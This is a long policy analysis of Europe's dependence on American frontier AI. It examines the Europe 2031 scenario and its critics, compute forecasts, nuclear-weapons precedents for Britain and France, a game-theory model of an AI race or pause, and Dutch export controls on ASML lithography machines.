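The EU has more leverage than Britain because its market is larger and ASML's machines are essential to chipmaking. But using either means getting member governments with different interests to agree. A country hoping for an American data centre, for example, may not want to provoke Washington.

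The AI Act gives the EU more influence over frontier AI than any other middle power has. However, the AI Office has not yet shown that it would order a leading American model off the market.

Protection against a cut-off varies by task. A prepared ministry could move its translation and paperwork to Mistral's models on European servers, but its security team would have a harder time replacing a model like Mythos 5.

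## The Europe 2031 scenario: how a rich region could lose its influence

So far, dependence on American AI has left the EU without some new models for a few weeks. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, describes how the same dependence could break up the Union within five years. The scenario includes dates, growth rates and a final ultimatum, which make it easier to test than Leicht's more general description of the danger.

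### Who wrote it and why it spread

Seven people signed the English edition, which came out on 11 June 2026. Daan Juijn directs research at Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants Europe to prepare for very powerful AI. Judith Dada is a partner at a venture capital fund and advises the German government. Michiel Bakker teaches at MIT and works for Google DeepMind. The German edition of 22 June adds an eighth name, Maximilian Negele. Leicht isn't an author, but according to the acknowledgements his advice "heavily shaped" the storyline, so the scenario shouldn't count as independent support for his view.

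Europe 2031 is an 18,000-word novella edited by the writer Tom Chivers. It follows Caroline Dubois, a trade official at the European Commission who can't get her bosses to take AI seriously. She texts with Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco. Apart from these two characters' lives, the novella presents everything up to June 2026 as fact. After that it is speculative, and invented companies replace the real ones.

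Europe 2031's *About* (2026) describes the storyline as "not meant to be a prediction" and asks readers to accept only that this kind of future is plausible enough to take very seriously. Dada (2026), announcing the scenario on her blog, called it an exercise in "disciplined imagination".

Timing helped the scenario spread. It came out one day before the US government blocked Fable 5, according to ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026). In the story, Washington starts rationing Europe's use of AI in 2029, so readers saw something similar happen three years early. Members of the European Parliament read it, according to Gizmodo's hostile account, *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. The technology policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner noticed that, within weeks, people in the closed-door meetings she attended had gone from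 asking how Europe could become sovereign to insisting that it needed access to the best proprietary models at any cost.

### The chain of events

| Link | What happens in the story | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | 2025–26: officials take DeepSeek's cheap model as proof that Europe can catch up, and GPT-5's weak launch as proof of a bubble | Largely happened, but hard to measure |
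| Low compute | 2026: Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute | Supported by data |
| Access as a favour | 2026: Washington gets a say in who uses Mythos and later models | Happened |
| Ban on open-weight models | 2027: the US and China both restrict releases after a wave of cyberattacks | Assumed |
| Diverging growth | 2028: the American economy grows by 3.8% and Europe's by 1.6% | Direction plausible, size assumed |
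| Rationing by country | 2029: most of Europe loses half its use of American frontier models | Assumed, with precedents |
| Purchase of industries | 2030: American AI companies take over European carmakers and toolmakers | Assumed |
| Loss of the last card | 2031: Washington demands control of ASML | Assumed |

Caroline's meetings in Europe 2031 are fictional, so they aren't evidence that officials were slow to see the danger. The public record fits the claim, though. Von der Leyen's €200 billion plan, for example, contained little new money. Europe 2031 also states as fact that Commission staff effectively couldn't use Claude or ChatGPT on their work devices. Its *Summary* (2026) gives a good reason why DeepSeek's success misled people. Efficiency doesn't replace compute, because a lab with more chips finds the next shortcut more easily.

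The ban on open-weight models is the first step in the scenario with no real-world counterpart. In June 2027, a Chinese lab releases a model that hacks as well as Mythos, and criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their computers. Organisations that switched to European AI ahead of a law requiring critical public services to use it by 2032 suffer most because their defences are weaker. Washington and Beijing then clamp down on open-weight releases.

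The attacks are plausible and could come sooner than in the scenario, since a DeepSeek model took second place on an independent hacking test in October 2026. The clampdown on open models is less plausible. China's draft export rules of the same month make exceptions for open-source releases, and the House committee chairs who distrust Chinese open models want more American ones. Kaltheuner doubts that Beijing would give up open models, its most effective competitive tool. A wave of attacks on hospitals might persuade both governments to restrict them, but Europeans could still run the models they had already downloaded.

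The 2029 rationing rule covers inference, or running finished models. Countries in the top tier, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, can buy as much as they like. China, Russia and Iran get nothing. About a hundred countries in between, including most of Europe, must share 25% of each American provider's frontier inference. European customers alone already use nearly that much. If the other countries in their tier use about the same amount, everyone in the tier has to cut their use by about half.

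The Biden administration published a real rule with this structure in January 2025. It set three tiers for exports of AI chips, with Germany and France in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the middle one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. While it lasted, the real ban of June 2026 was harsher than the fictional rule.

In the scenario, American labs accept rationing because they can't serve all their customers anyway. Chips are scarce because ASML has increased its output of the most advanced chip-printing machines only from 60 to 85 a year. Any computing time that Europeans lose goes to Americans who were waiting for it. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn applies the same reasoning to European law, saying that American companies that couldn't meet demand at home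 would no longer fear losing the European market. Chips were scarce in 2026, but Anthropic also offered discounts that summer, which a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to do.

In the scenario, the American economy grows 3.8% a year and Europe's grows 1.6%, so the American economy gains nearly 7% on Europe's in three years and 24% in ten. That would hurt Europe, but three years of it wouldn't normally cause a currency crisis. To get to a euro crisis by early 2031, Europe 2031 adds higher interest rates, a collapse in graduate hiring and a 9% fall in French corporate tax revenue. Each is possible, but the scenario doesn't estimate how likely they are to happen together.

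The purchase of Europe's industries is the least convincing step in the scenario. In it, Germany's largest carmaker is worth €18 billion by 2030, 80% below its peak, and the leading American AI company wants its factories for building robots. The German government blocks the sale, the US government puts tariffs on European cars, and within weeks Germany agrees to a takeover that both sides call a partnership. The state of Lower Saxony has enough votes to block major decisions at Volkswagen, Germany's largest carmaker today, so smaller toolmakers would be easier to buy.

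In the scenario, ASML is Europe's last source of leverage. Washington demands a controlling vote over the company's output and customers, and threatens to end all access to American AI if the EU refuses. In reality, Washington has pressed the Dutch for years to limit ASML's sales to China, with a good deal of success, but it has never demanded control of the company. By this point in the scenario, Europe has no secure access to frontier models and no good substitute for them. It can't risk using its leverage because the Americans have enough machines to outlast it.

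The full scenario is unlikely to come true because it depends on so many assumptions. If each of the last five steps had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be 17%. But Europe could become irrelevant without every step, such as the sale of its car factories. If rationing and diverging growth were enough, the chance would be 49% at the same odds. The 70% is arbitrary, but the difference between the two results shows why it's a mistake to dismiss the scenario because of its least plausible step.

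### The compute forecast

Europe 2031 includes a forecast of the world's total AI compute in 2031, measured in gigawatts. It starts from an earlier estimate by the AI Futures Project of 435 gigawatts by 2030. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a similar scenario about the race between the US and China to build superhuman AI.

Juijn and colleagues expect world capacity to grow more slowly, mainly because ASML's machines are in short supply. Capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and they expect this to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. If the multiple fell by the same proportion each year, capacity would grow roughly 12.5-fold in five years (2.2 × 1.91 × 1.66 × 1.44 × 1.25). The world had about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, so it would have about 375 five years later, close to their own figure of 373.

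Europe 2031 then checks whether the world could make that many chips. About 700 of ASML's most advanced machines should exist by 2031, which could in theory print enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. Some of the machines will make chips for other products, such as phones, and memory or packaging may run short. If only half the machines' capacity goes to AI, the total falls to 390 to 430 gigawatts, which is still enough for the forecast.

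Europe 2031 counts Europe's known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Their total capacity grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with more than a third of it in France. Despite this roughly tenfold growth, Europe's share of the world total rises only from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just over 5%. The United States would have a little under 70% and China about 15%.

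The near-term numbers are not entirely consistent. If the world's 30 gigawatts grow 2.2-fold during 2026, the year-end total will be 66 gigawatts, and Europe's 2 gigawatts will be 3% of that rather than 5%. The 2031 figure also depends on companies building what they have announced. Fluidstack, a cloud company, has already dropped its plan for a site of about one gigawatt near Paris. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some projects will fail, but adds that its list probably misses others that companies haven't made public.

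Even if the forecast in Europe 2031 is off by half, Europe's share will be small. The forecast does much less to support the paper's claim that a larger share would make Washington hesitate. Europe 2031 calls for a 15% share by 2031, or about 55 gigawatts, which Kaltheuner calculates would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. American companies would own much of that hardware.

### Who keeps the gains from AI?

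The chain leads to ruin only if losing frontier AI is far worse than losing most other imports. Juijn and colleagues think it is, because AI is an input to almost everything else. People in a country that can't import cars drive older ones, but if a country can't get enough AI, its drug researchers, engineers and security teams all fall behind their foreign rivals at once, and the supplier decides how far. In the story, a Milan law firm that charged high fees for its knowledge of Italian law loses business to an American firm whose AI handles Italian, French and German law together.

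But Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argues that an economy can depend on an input without the supplier keeping most of the profit. AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, manual workers, experts' know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Makers of general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry uses, have often kept only a small fraction of the gain, and competition between labs may push prices down. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the gain could go to other countries.

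Forethought offers this as a hope that depends on middle powers keeping their access to frontier models. By default, it expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States might end up producing 99% of the world's output, an even bleaker outcome than the one in *Europe 2031*.

A simple example shows how much the model makers' share matters. Suppose companies using AI add $1,000 billion a year to the world's output: $400 billion in the US, $300 billion in Europe and $300 billion in the rest of the world. All the model makers are American, and they charge every user the same percentage of its gain.

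| Model makers' share | American gain | European gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $460 billion | $270 billion | 1.7 to 1 |
| 30% | $580 billion | $210 billion | 2.8 to 1 |
| 60% | $760 billion | $120 billion | 6.3 to 1 |

The American economy is about one and a half times the size of the EU's. If the model makers take 10%, the two economies therefore grow by similar percentages, and Europe loses little ground. If they take 60%, Europe falls further behind every year, even though it uses AI just as well.

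Suppose Europeans can also use an open-weight model that gives them 80% of the same gain, or $240 billion, and costs $20 billion to run, leaving them $220 billion. The American companies then can't take more than about 27% of the European gain, because above that their customers would do better to switch. A ban on open-weight models removes this limit and makes a cut-off much more damaging. If the American companies take 10%, losing their models costs Europe $50 billion a year when it has the open-weight model to fall back on and $270 billion when it doesn't.

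This is why the scenario depends on the ban, although the ban is one of its shakier assumptions. The example also shows a limit of Forethought's argument. Cheap frontier models raise Europe's income but make it less independent, because customers lose more in a cut-off when the makers have been charging them less.

So far, the labs have kept very little. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and Kaltheuner notes that the labs together have lost tens of billions of dollars. However, the share in the example should also include what Nvidia and the hyperscalers earn from AI, since they are American too. Some of their profit returns to Europe through pension funds that own their shares. Kaltheuner also describes how the labs might raise their share later by selling AI "digital workers" that become so embedded in a company's routines that removing them would cost too much.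 Customers would then stay even if a cheaper model were just as good.

### How fast can companies and governments change?

Juijn and colleagues expect AI's impact to match or exceed that of the industrial revolution within years rather than decades. That requires companies and public bodies to change how they work almost as fast as the models improve.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", doubt that this will happen. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, explains how they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. They think most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and that diffusion has barely begun. American factories similarly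 took about four decades after the first power stations to get large productivity gains from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now expect capabilities to keep improving fast and take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. But they still think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see AI doing far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Much of the work in ministries, hospitals and law firms is open-ended.

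If they're right that adoption will be slow, fewer European companies will have rebuilt themselves around American models by 2029, so losing access to them will do less harm, and Europe will have longer to prepare. But in the scenario, slow organisations are part of what ruins Europe. American companies reorganise around AI in months, while European ones take years because of employment law and cautious managers. Slow adoption protects Europe only if Americans are slow as well. It also doesn't slow down criminals, who can use a new hacking model the day they download it.

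Europe 2031 said in June that Anthropic was on course for annualised revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year. It would get there if revenue grew as fast in the fourth quarter as it did in the third. Customers are therefore buying AI about as fast as the scenario projected, but it's less clear how much more they produce with it.

European governments have moved more slowly than they do in the scenario, where they announce four more gigafactories in September 2026. In reality, EuroHPC JU spent that autumn extending the deadlines for the first ones.

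### The critics and the authors' replies

Some of the supposedly factual chapters of "Europe 2031" are too generous to the companies. The scenario says Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but the two companies had signed only a letter of intent for a staged investment, and Nvidia had invested much less by the time the scenario was published. It also mentions OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle without saying that the contract depends on OpenAI being able to pay for years to come. The later steps in the scenario don't depend on either deal, and Caroline's colleagues do call such arrangements circular and unstable.

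The authors did most of the work on Europe 2031 in their free time, took no money from the AI industry and got limited support from Arq Foundation for costs such as the website and translation. Their answer on funding doesn't name Arq's donors. Google, which employs Bakker, would probably build some of the data centres they recommend, though he and the others took part in a personal capacity. The original acknowledgements on the site also included an anonymous contributor, who was later removed (Europe 2031, 2026). None of this makes the arguments wrong, but a group trying to change European policy at this scale should say who funds its think tank.

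Sarah Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that other scenarios were just as plausible. In one of her examples, Europe weakens its environmental and labour standards to attract data centres but remains just as exposed to American pressure, because the leading labs are still American. She also worries that *Europe 2031* treats an AI race as inevitable and ignores efforts to slow it down. A commenter defended the scenario by saying that a fire alarm "is not the same as the fire-safety report". Weiler replied that a badly chosen action can be worse than none, which is a fair answer because *Europe 2031* also recommends a particular course of action.

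The authors reply that they focused on sovereignty deliberately. They think advanced AI has a serious chance of going badly wrong, but that a Europe without influence could do little about it. They also argue that building data centres in Europe wouldn't speed up AI overall, because manufacturers already make chips at close to full capacity, so chips for European data centres would otherwise go to places like Texas.

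Max von Thun argues in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that inviting American companies to build those data centres would make the bleak future far more likely. He includes his own short story, in which Europe "mistook dependence for pragmatism". Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners, but that relying on them alone is no longer feasible.

Kaltheuner's main criticism is that the scenario is a bet presented as a story. She argues that governments can make the mistake of ignoring a real danger, or of spending billions and suspending normal rules for one that never arrives. Juijn and colleagues describe the first mistake over six fictional years and hardly consider the second. She also points out that the lead of the best models over the rest has shrunk from as much as two years in 2023–24 to three or four months, so the scenario works only if that trend reverses. The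 shrinking lead is good evidence that some labs can keep up with the American ones, but the labs that have done so are Chinese, so it is weaker evidence that a European lab such as Mistral can.

Europe 2031 allows for some doubt in its epilogue, set in 2034, where Caroline wonders whether leaders who had followed her advice would have lost office to populists who then undid everything. But she never considers what Europe would have done with 55 gigawatts of data centres if AI had turned out to matter less than she thought.

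## Military consequences, and the precedent of nuclear weapons

The losses in the Europe 2031 scenario are mainly economic. Falling behind could be worse for an army than for a factory, because a factory can still produce goods with older AI, but an army might have to fight an opponent whose AI is newer. Leicht describes AI as a force multiplier, which makes a country's existing forces and industry more effective. If AI made one army's equipment 50% more effective and its opponent's only 10%, the opponent would need over a third more equipment to stay level.

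### What is happening now and what is forecast

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, list military advantages that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful mental work. Most of the effects they describe are still forecasts. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Negele, Juijn and a third author later worked on Europe 2031, so the two works aren't independent.

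| Military task | Seen by December 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack and defence | Models find and exploit software flaws, and some attacks run largely without people | Attacks too fast and numerous for human defenders |
| Intelligence and planning | American agencies use commercial models | Systems that combine every source and draft plans within minutes |
| Autonomous weapons | Drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target | Large fleets that coordinate themselves |
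| Nuclear forces | No public case of AI exposing a missile submarine | Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, and much better missile defence |

The effects on cyber security are the most advanced, which is why so many governments wanted Mythos. But a country without the best model isn't defenceless. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that basic precautions would blunt much of what the new models can do (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

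Dependence on an ally's models is a separate danger that would matter most during a war. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards peace talks. An ally that used American models to sort intelligence and plan operations could lose them just as abruptly. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 against American wishes, the United States used financial pressure to force them to stop. In a similar dispute today, it could also cut off any American models they used for military planning.

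Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, acknowledged in March 2026 that the concentration of AI development in a few overseas jurisdictions made it harder for Britain to get the capabilities it wants while keeping "the assurance and freedom of action we need". His written answer, UK Parliament's *National Security* (2026), proposes cooperation with trusted allies, engagement with industry, and investment at home. The American ban three months later made cooperation with allies look like a weaker remedy.

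Keeping the servers in Britain wouldn't solve this. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run the software that manages most of the servers and could disable those servers from abroad.

### How Britain lost American nuclear help and regained it

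Leicht reminds American allies how hard it was to get nuclear technology from the United States. Britain lost access to nuclear technology it had helped to invent, which is the closest precedent for an ally being cut off from a decisive technology.

In 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. Britain's project was then ahead of the American one. When Washington proposed a joint project in August 1941, British officials didn't reply. Within a year the Americans were pulling ahead, and the minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Britain joined the American programme as a junior partner in 1943.

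Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue cooperating after the war. But Roosevelt died the following April, and the agreement didn't bind his successor. American officials couldn't find their copy, because someone had filed it among a naval aide's papers.

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It banned Americans from passing nuclear secrets to any other country, including Britain, with death as the maximum penalty. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. Lutnick's order of June 2026 similarly covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

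The act took effect on 1 January 1947, and a week later a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. At a meeting the previous October, some of them had balked at the cost of a uranium plant, but Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on going ahead "whatever it costs". An American secretary of state had just talked down to him, and he didn't want that to happen to his successors.

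Two advantages helped Britain recover. Some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought their knowledge home. Britain also shared control of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and by the end of 1947 it had 1,900 tons of ore in Lancashire that the Americans wanted. In January 1948 it gave them access to the ore in return for some technical information. The same deal ended Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used a nuclear weapon.

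In 1949 Washington offered to supply American bombs if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain refused because it didn't want to depend on another country for such important weapons. It tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device, a far more powerful kind of weapon, and Britain was years behind again. The congressional committee that oversaw nuclear policy saw little to gain from sharing with Britain.

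Cooperation resumed only in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which frightened Americans into wanting help from allies, and Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November. Historians can't fully separate the effects of events five weeks apart, but Sputnik probably determined the timing. Britain's own programme made it eligible, because Congress allowed the fullest sharing only with countries that had made substantial progress themselves, and only Britain qualified.

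The agreement was very valuable to Britain. One British scientist estimated that a single meeting that September advanced British knowledge by two years. An American warhead design cut the cost of one type of British bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. But Britain soon depended on the United States again. When Washington cancelled a missile Britain had planned to buy, Britain had to negotiate for another. British submarines still carry American missiles with British warheads.

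### France's independent force, and what the weapons cost

France got no such agreement. Its government started a weapons programme in 1954, and Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, wanted a force that didn't depend on the Americans. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, had weapons in service by 1964 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, more than eight years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken five years between the same two steps. The French force wasn't fully independent, since its bombers used American-built refuelling aircraft.

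Both countries could bear the cost. In Hansard (1960), the British defence minister expected the strategic deterrent to take about 10% of the defence budget. He repeated the figure in Hansard (1962), but wouldn't disclose details of weapons research and production. Hansard (1966) gives about 6% for nuclear strategic forces that year. Lord Robertson, a former head of NATO, recently put the deterrent at 25% of the defence budget, according to Forces News.

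The deterrent's share of the defence budget has risen because Britain's defence budget has shrunk relative to the economy, from a little over 6% of national income in the early 1960s to about 2.4% now. The deterrent has cost about 0.6% of national income in both periods, though the figures may not cover exactly the same things.

New Statesman (2026) argues that France has kept greater control of its weapons than Britain at a lower cost, although the two countries' accounts are hard to compare. France's military spending plan for 2024 to 2030 allocates about 13% to nuclear deterrence.

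Today, 0.6% of Britain's national income is about £18 billion a year, roughly half of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Matching one frontier lab would therefore cost Britain about twice as much as its nuclear force does.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that Europe develop "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. The term is based on a comparison with Japan, which has no nuclear bomb but has the plutonium, industry and experts to build one fairly quickly. Building all of Europe's digital technology independently would take an estimated $300 billion and a decade, which Ward-Jackson and McBride consider unaffordable.

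Their plan relies on open-weight models. Permanent national labs would practise adapting these models, as Singapore already does for South-East Asian languages. Governments would pay for shared data and computing power, train experts, and get used to switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, in a commitment like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

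This is a sensible precaution, but Japan's plutonium is already in Japan, while Europe would need to have the chips installed and under its control before the crisis. The country cutting off the models could block chip exports too. Pre-training a large model could easily take longer than the June ban lasted, so in a short crisis the useful part of the plan would be the models already available.

Latency also deters less in AI than with nuclear weapons. A crude bomb can destroy a city even if the enemy has thousands of better ones. General Pierre Marie Gallois, who helped design France's strategy, assumed that French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities and argued that "France is not a prize worthy of ten Russian cities". By this reasoning, France didn't need to match the Soviet arsenal to deter an attack.

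A second-best AI model doesn't give its owner a threat comparable to nuclear weapons, because the opponent may have a better model. Some defensive work is closer to the nuclear case, because a repaired flaw stays repaired however good the attacker's model becomes. A fallback model can also make another country less tempted to cut off Europe's access to AI, since that country would gain less by doing so. But the fallback only limits the harm to Europe and doesn't give Europe a way to inflict harm in return.

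AI also becomes obsolete much faster than nuclear weapons. Britain's 1952 bomb was better than the American bombs of 1946, so it was at most six years behind, and it could still have devastated a capital city. Negele and colleagues note that six years before their 2025 report, general-purpose AI struggled to write coherent text. If a government built a model and then stopped, the model would soon have no military value, whereas a submarine can stay in service for decades.

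In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A cheap national model like this might serve ministries well, but American labs would have little to learn from it, so it wouldn't win Britain American cooperation as the hydrogen bomb did in 1958.

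Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. The McMahon Act put American nuclear technology under a government commission, and no company could sell Britain a bomb. Frontier AI belongs to private labs that want foreign customers, so a British ministry can normally buy it by contract. Britain's nuclear access is more secure, however, because the 1958 agreement is a treaty, which the two governments extended indefinitely in 2024. No comparable treaty protects Britain's access to frontier models.

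### Would nuclear weapons keep Britain and France relevant?

Britain's nuclear deterrent would almost certainly matter in a war with Russia, because no Russian planner could ignore weapons that might destroy Moscow. Robertson, who has spent years arguing for stronger defences, called it "the one thing that moves the dial inside the Kremlin".

Nuclear weapons have much less effect on Washington's decisions about AI. The June order covered both countries, and neither could plausibly threaten an ally with nuclear weapons over a software licence. Nuclear weapons gave Britain a voice in nuclear rules, as one of the three countries that negotiated the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, but they don't give it a similar place in US-China talks about AI.

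The weapons could also lose some of their value if AI made them easier to find or shoot down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review fears that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile shield that nothing could get through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.)

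Small nuclear forces would be the most vulnerable if Fearon is wrong. Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. If an enemy could track a lone submarine on patrol, Britain would lose most of its ability to retaliate, while France could still launch missiles from aircraft. The United States has more submarines at sea, but a breakthrough in detection might expose many of them at once.

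A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has a reason to launch early in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system, known as the "dead hand", though several nuclear states have recently promised to keep humans in control.

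### When would two racing powers stop?

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat, war or loss of control over the AI. They think China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, while Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" States outside the race would share at least the risks of war and loss of control.

The usual objection to a pause is that neither power would stop first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game between a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −C.

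A pausing state that wins always does so safely. A racing state has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure that the researchers base on expert surveys, which vary widely. Let p be a state's chance of winning, s the chance that it wins safely if it wins, and r the same chance for its rival. Its expected payoff is:

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

If both states race or both pause, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state improves its chance by racing while the other pauses, from 50% to 82% if the two are equal and σ is 0.1.

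The result depends mainly on C, the cost of catastrophe compared with the gain from a safe win. For σ = 0.1 and a winner who takes everything, the formulas give these values of C, above which each state prefers to pause:

| | Equal powers | Frontrunner has an 88% chance when both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the Laggard pauses | 1.6 | Always pauses |
| Frontrunner, if the Laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
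| Laggard, if the Frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, if the Frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Two equal powers both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If there is a clear leader and C is 2, the Frontrunner pauses while the Laggard races to overtake it. If C is above 3.6, both pause. All these thresholds are lower when the winner gains less of an advantage, so countries that expect to share the benefits of AI have less reason to race.

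The model shows that a pause can serve both powers' interests, but it makes pausing unusually attractive, because a state that pauses can still win, and wins with no risk of catastrophe. A real moratorium would postpone the prize for both sides, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence perfectly safe. The model also leaves out cheating and repeated decisions. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

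Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see catastrophe as damaging to them, which would make a pause more likely. Their examples include President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Polls show public concern, but they don't measure what either government would give up to avoid the risk.

### The states that don't choose the pace

A third state added to the model would have no move and no way to win. If both powers pause, it gets 1 − W. If both race, it gets 1 − W only 85% of the time and suffers the catastrophe in the other 15%. It therefore prefers a pause whenever catastrophe brings any loss, while two equal powers will consider one only if the loss, C, is at least 1.6 times the prize. If C is 1, for example, both powers race and the third state bears the same 15% risk without any chance of winning.

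Real middle powers have more complicated interests. Britain would rather see the United States win than China, and French patients might benefit if faster AI development led to new drugs sooner. Some middle powers can also influence the race from outside, by checking compliance with an agreement or by withholding equipment that chipmakers need.

A middle power could also join the race, as Britain did with nuclear weapons. But Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder, drawing on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. A successful European frontier lab would give Europe some influence over the pace of AI development, but would also make it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

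## Bargaining for access with chips, data centres and markets

A middle power can influence the AI race without joining it if the leading countries need something it makes. The Netherlands is the obvious example because the Dutch company ASML makes every machine that can print the most advanced chips. Without those machines, there would be no new AI chips from Nvidia or Google.

### ASML's machines

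ASML's lithography machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres, while the newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres.

The machine makes EUV light, which no ordinary lamp or laser produces, from molten tin. It fires 50,000 droplets a second through a vacuum, and a laser hits each one twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits the light. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so smoothly that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be less than a millimetre tall. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. A finished machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs around $200 million.

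ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV over 17 years. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

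### American parts and Dutch export licences

EUV is partly an American technology. Three US national laboratories did much of the early research in the 1990s, and ASML joined their programme after promising the US government that it would do some of the work in the United States. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes the light source. American law therefore covers the light source, which ASML can't do without, even when Cymer ships it to ASML.

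Washington first used this power against a sale to China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to Reuters, American officials checked whether American parts made up at least 25% of the machine's value, which would have let them block the sale themselves. The share was lower, so they lobbied the Dutch government instead and reminded it that the machine wouldn't work without the American parts. The licence expired in 2019 and the Dutch didn't renew it.

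The restrictions later spread to older machines:

| Date | New restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the more advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The US claims control over two older DUV models if they contain any American parts and are going to advanced Chinese chip factories |
| Late 2023 | The Netherlands partly revokes a licence it has already granted |
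| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licences for the same two older models |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |

Dutch ministers presented their rules as their own security decisions, and they had good reason to worry about advanced chips in Chinese weapons. But in October 2023 Washington showed that it would act itself if they moved too slowly, by cutting the 25% threshold to zero for the machines its new rule covered. The restriction stayed in place when the Dutch took over the licensing a year later. The Dutch kept some trade going in older equipment, and ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024.

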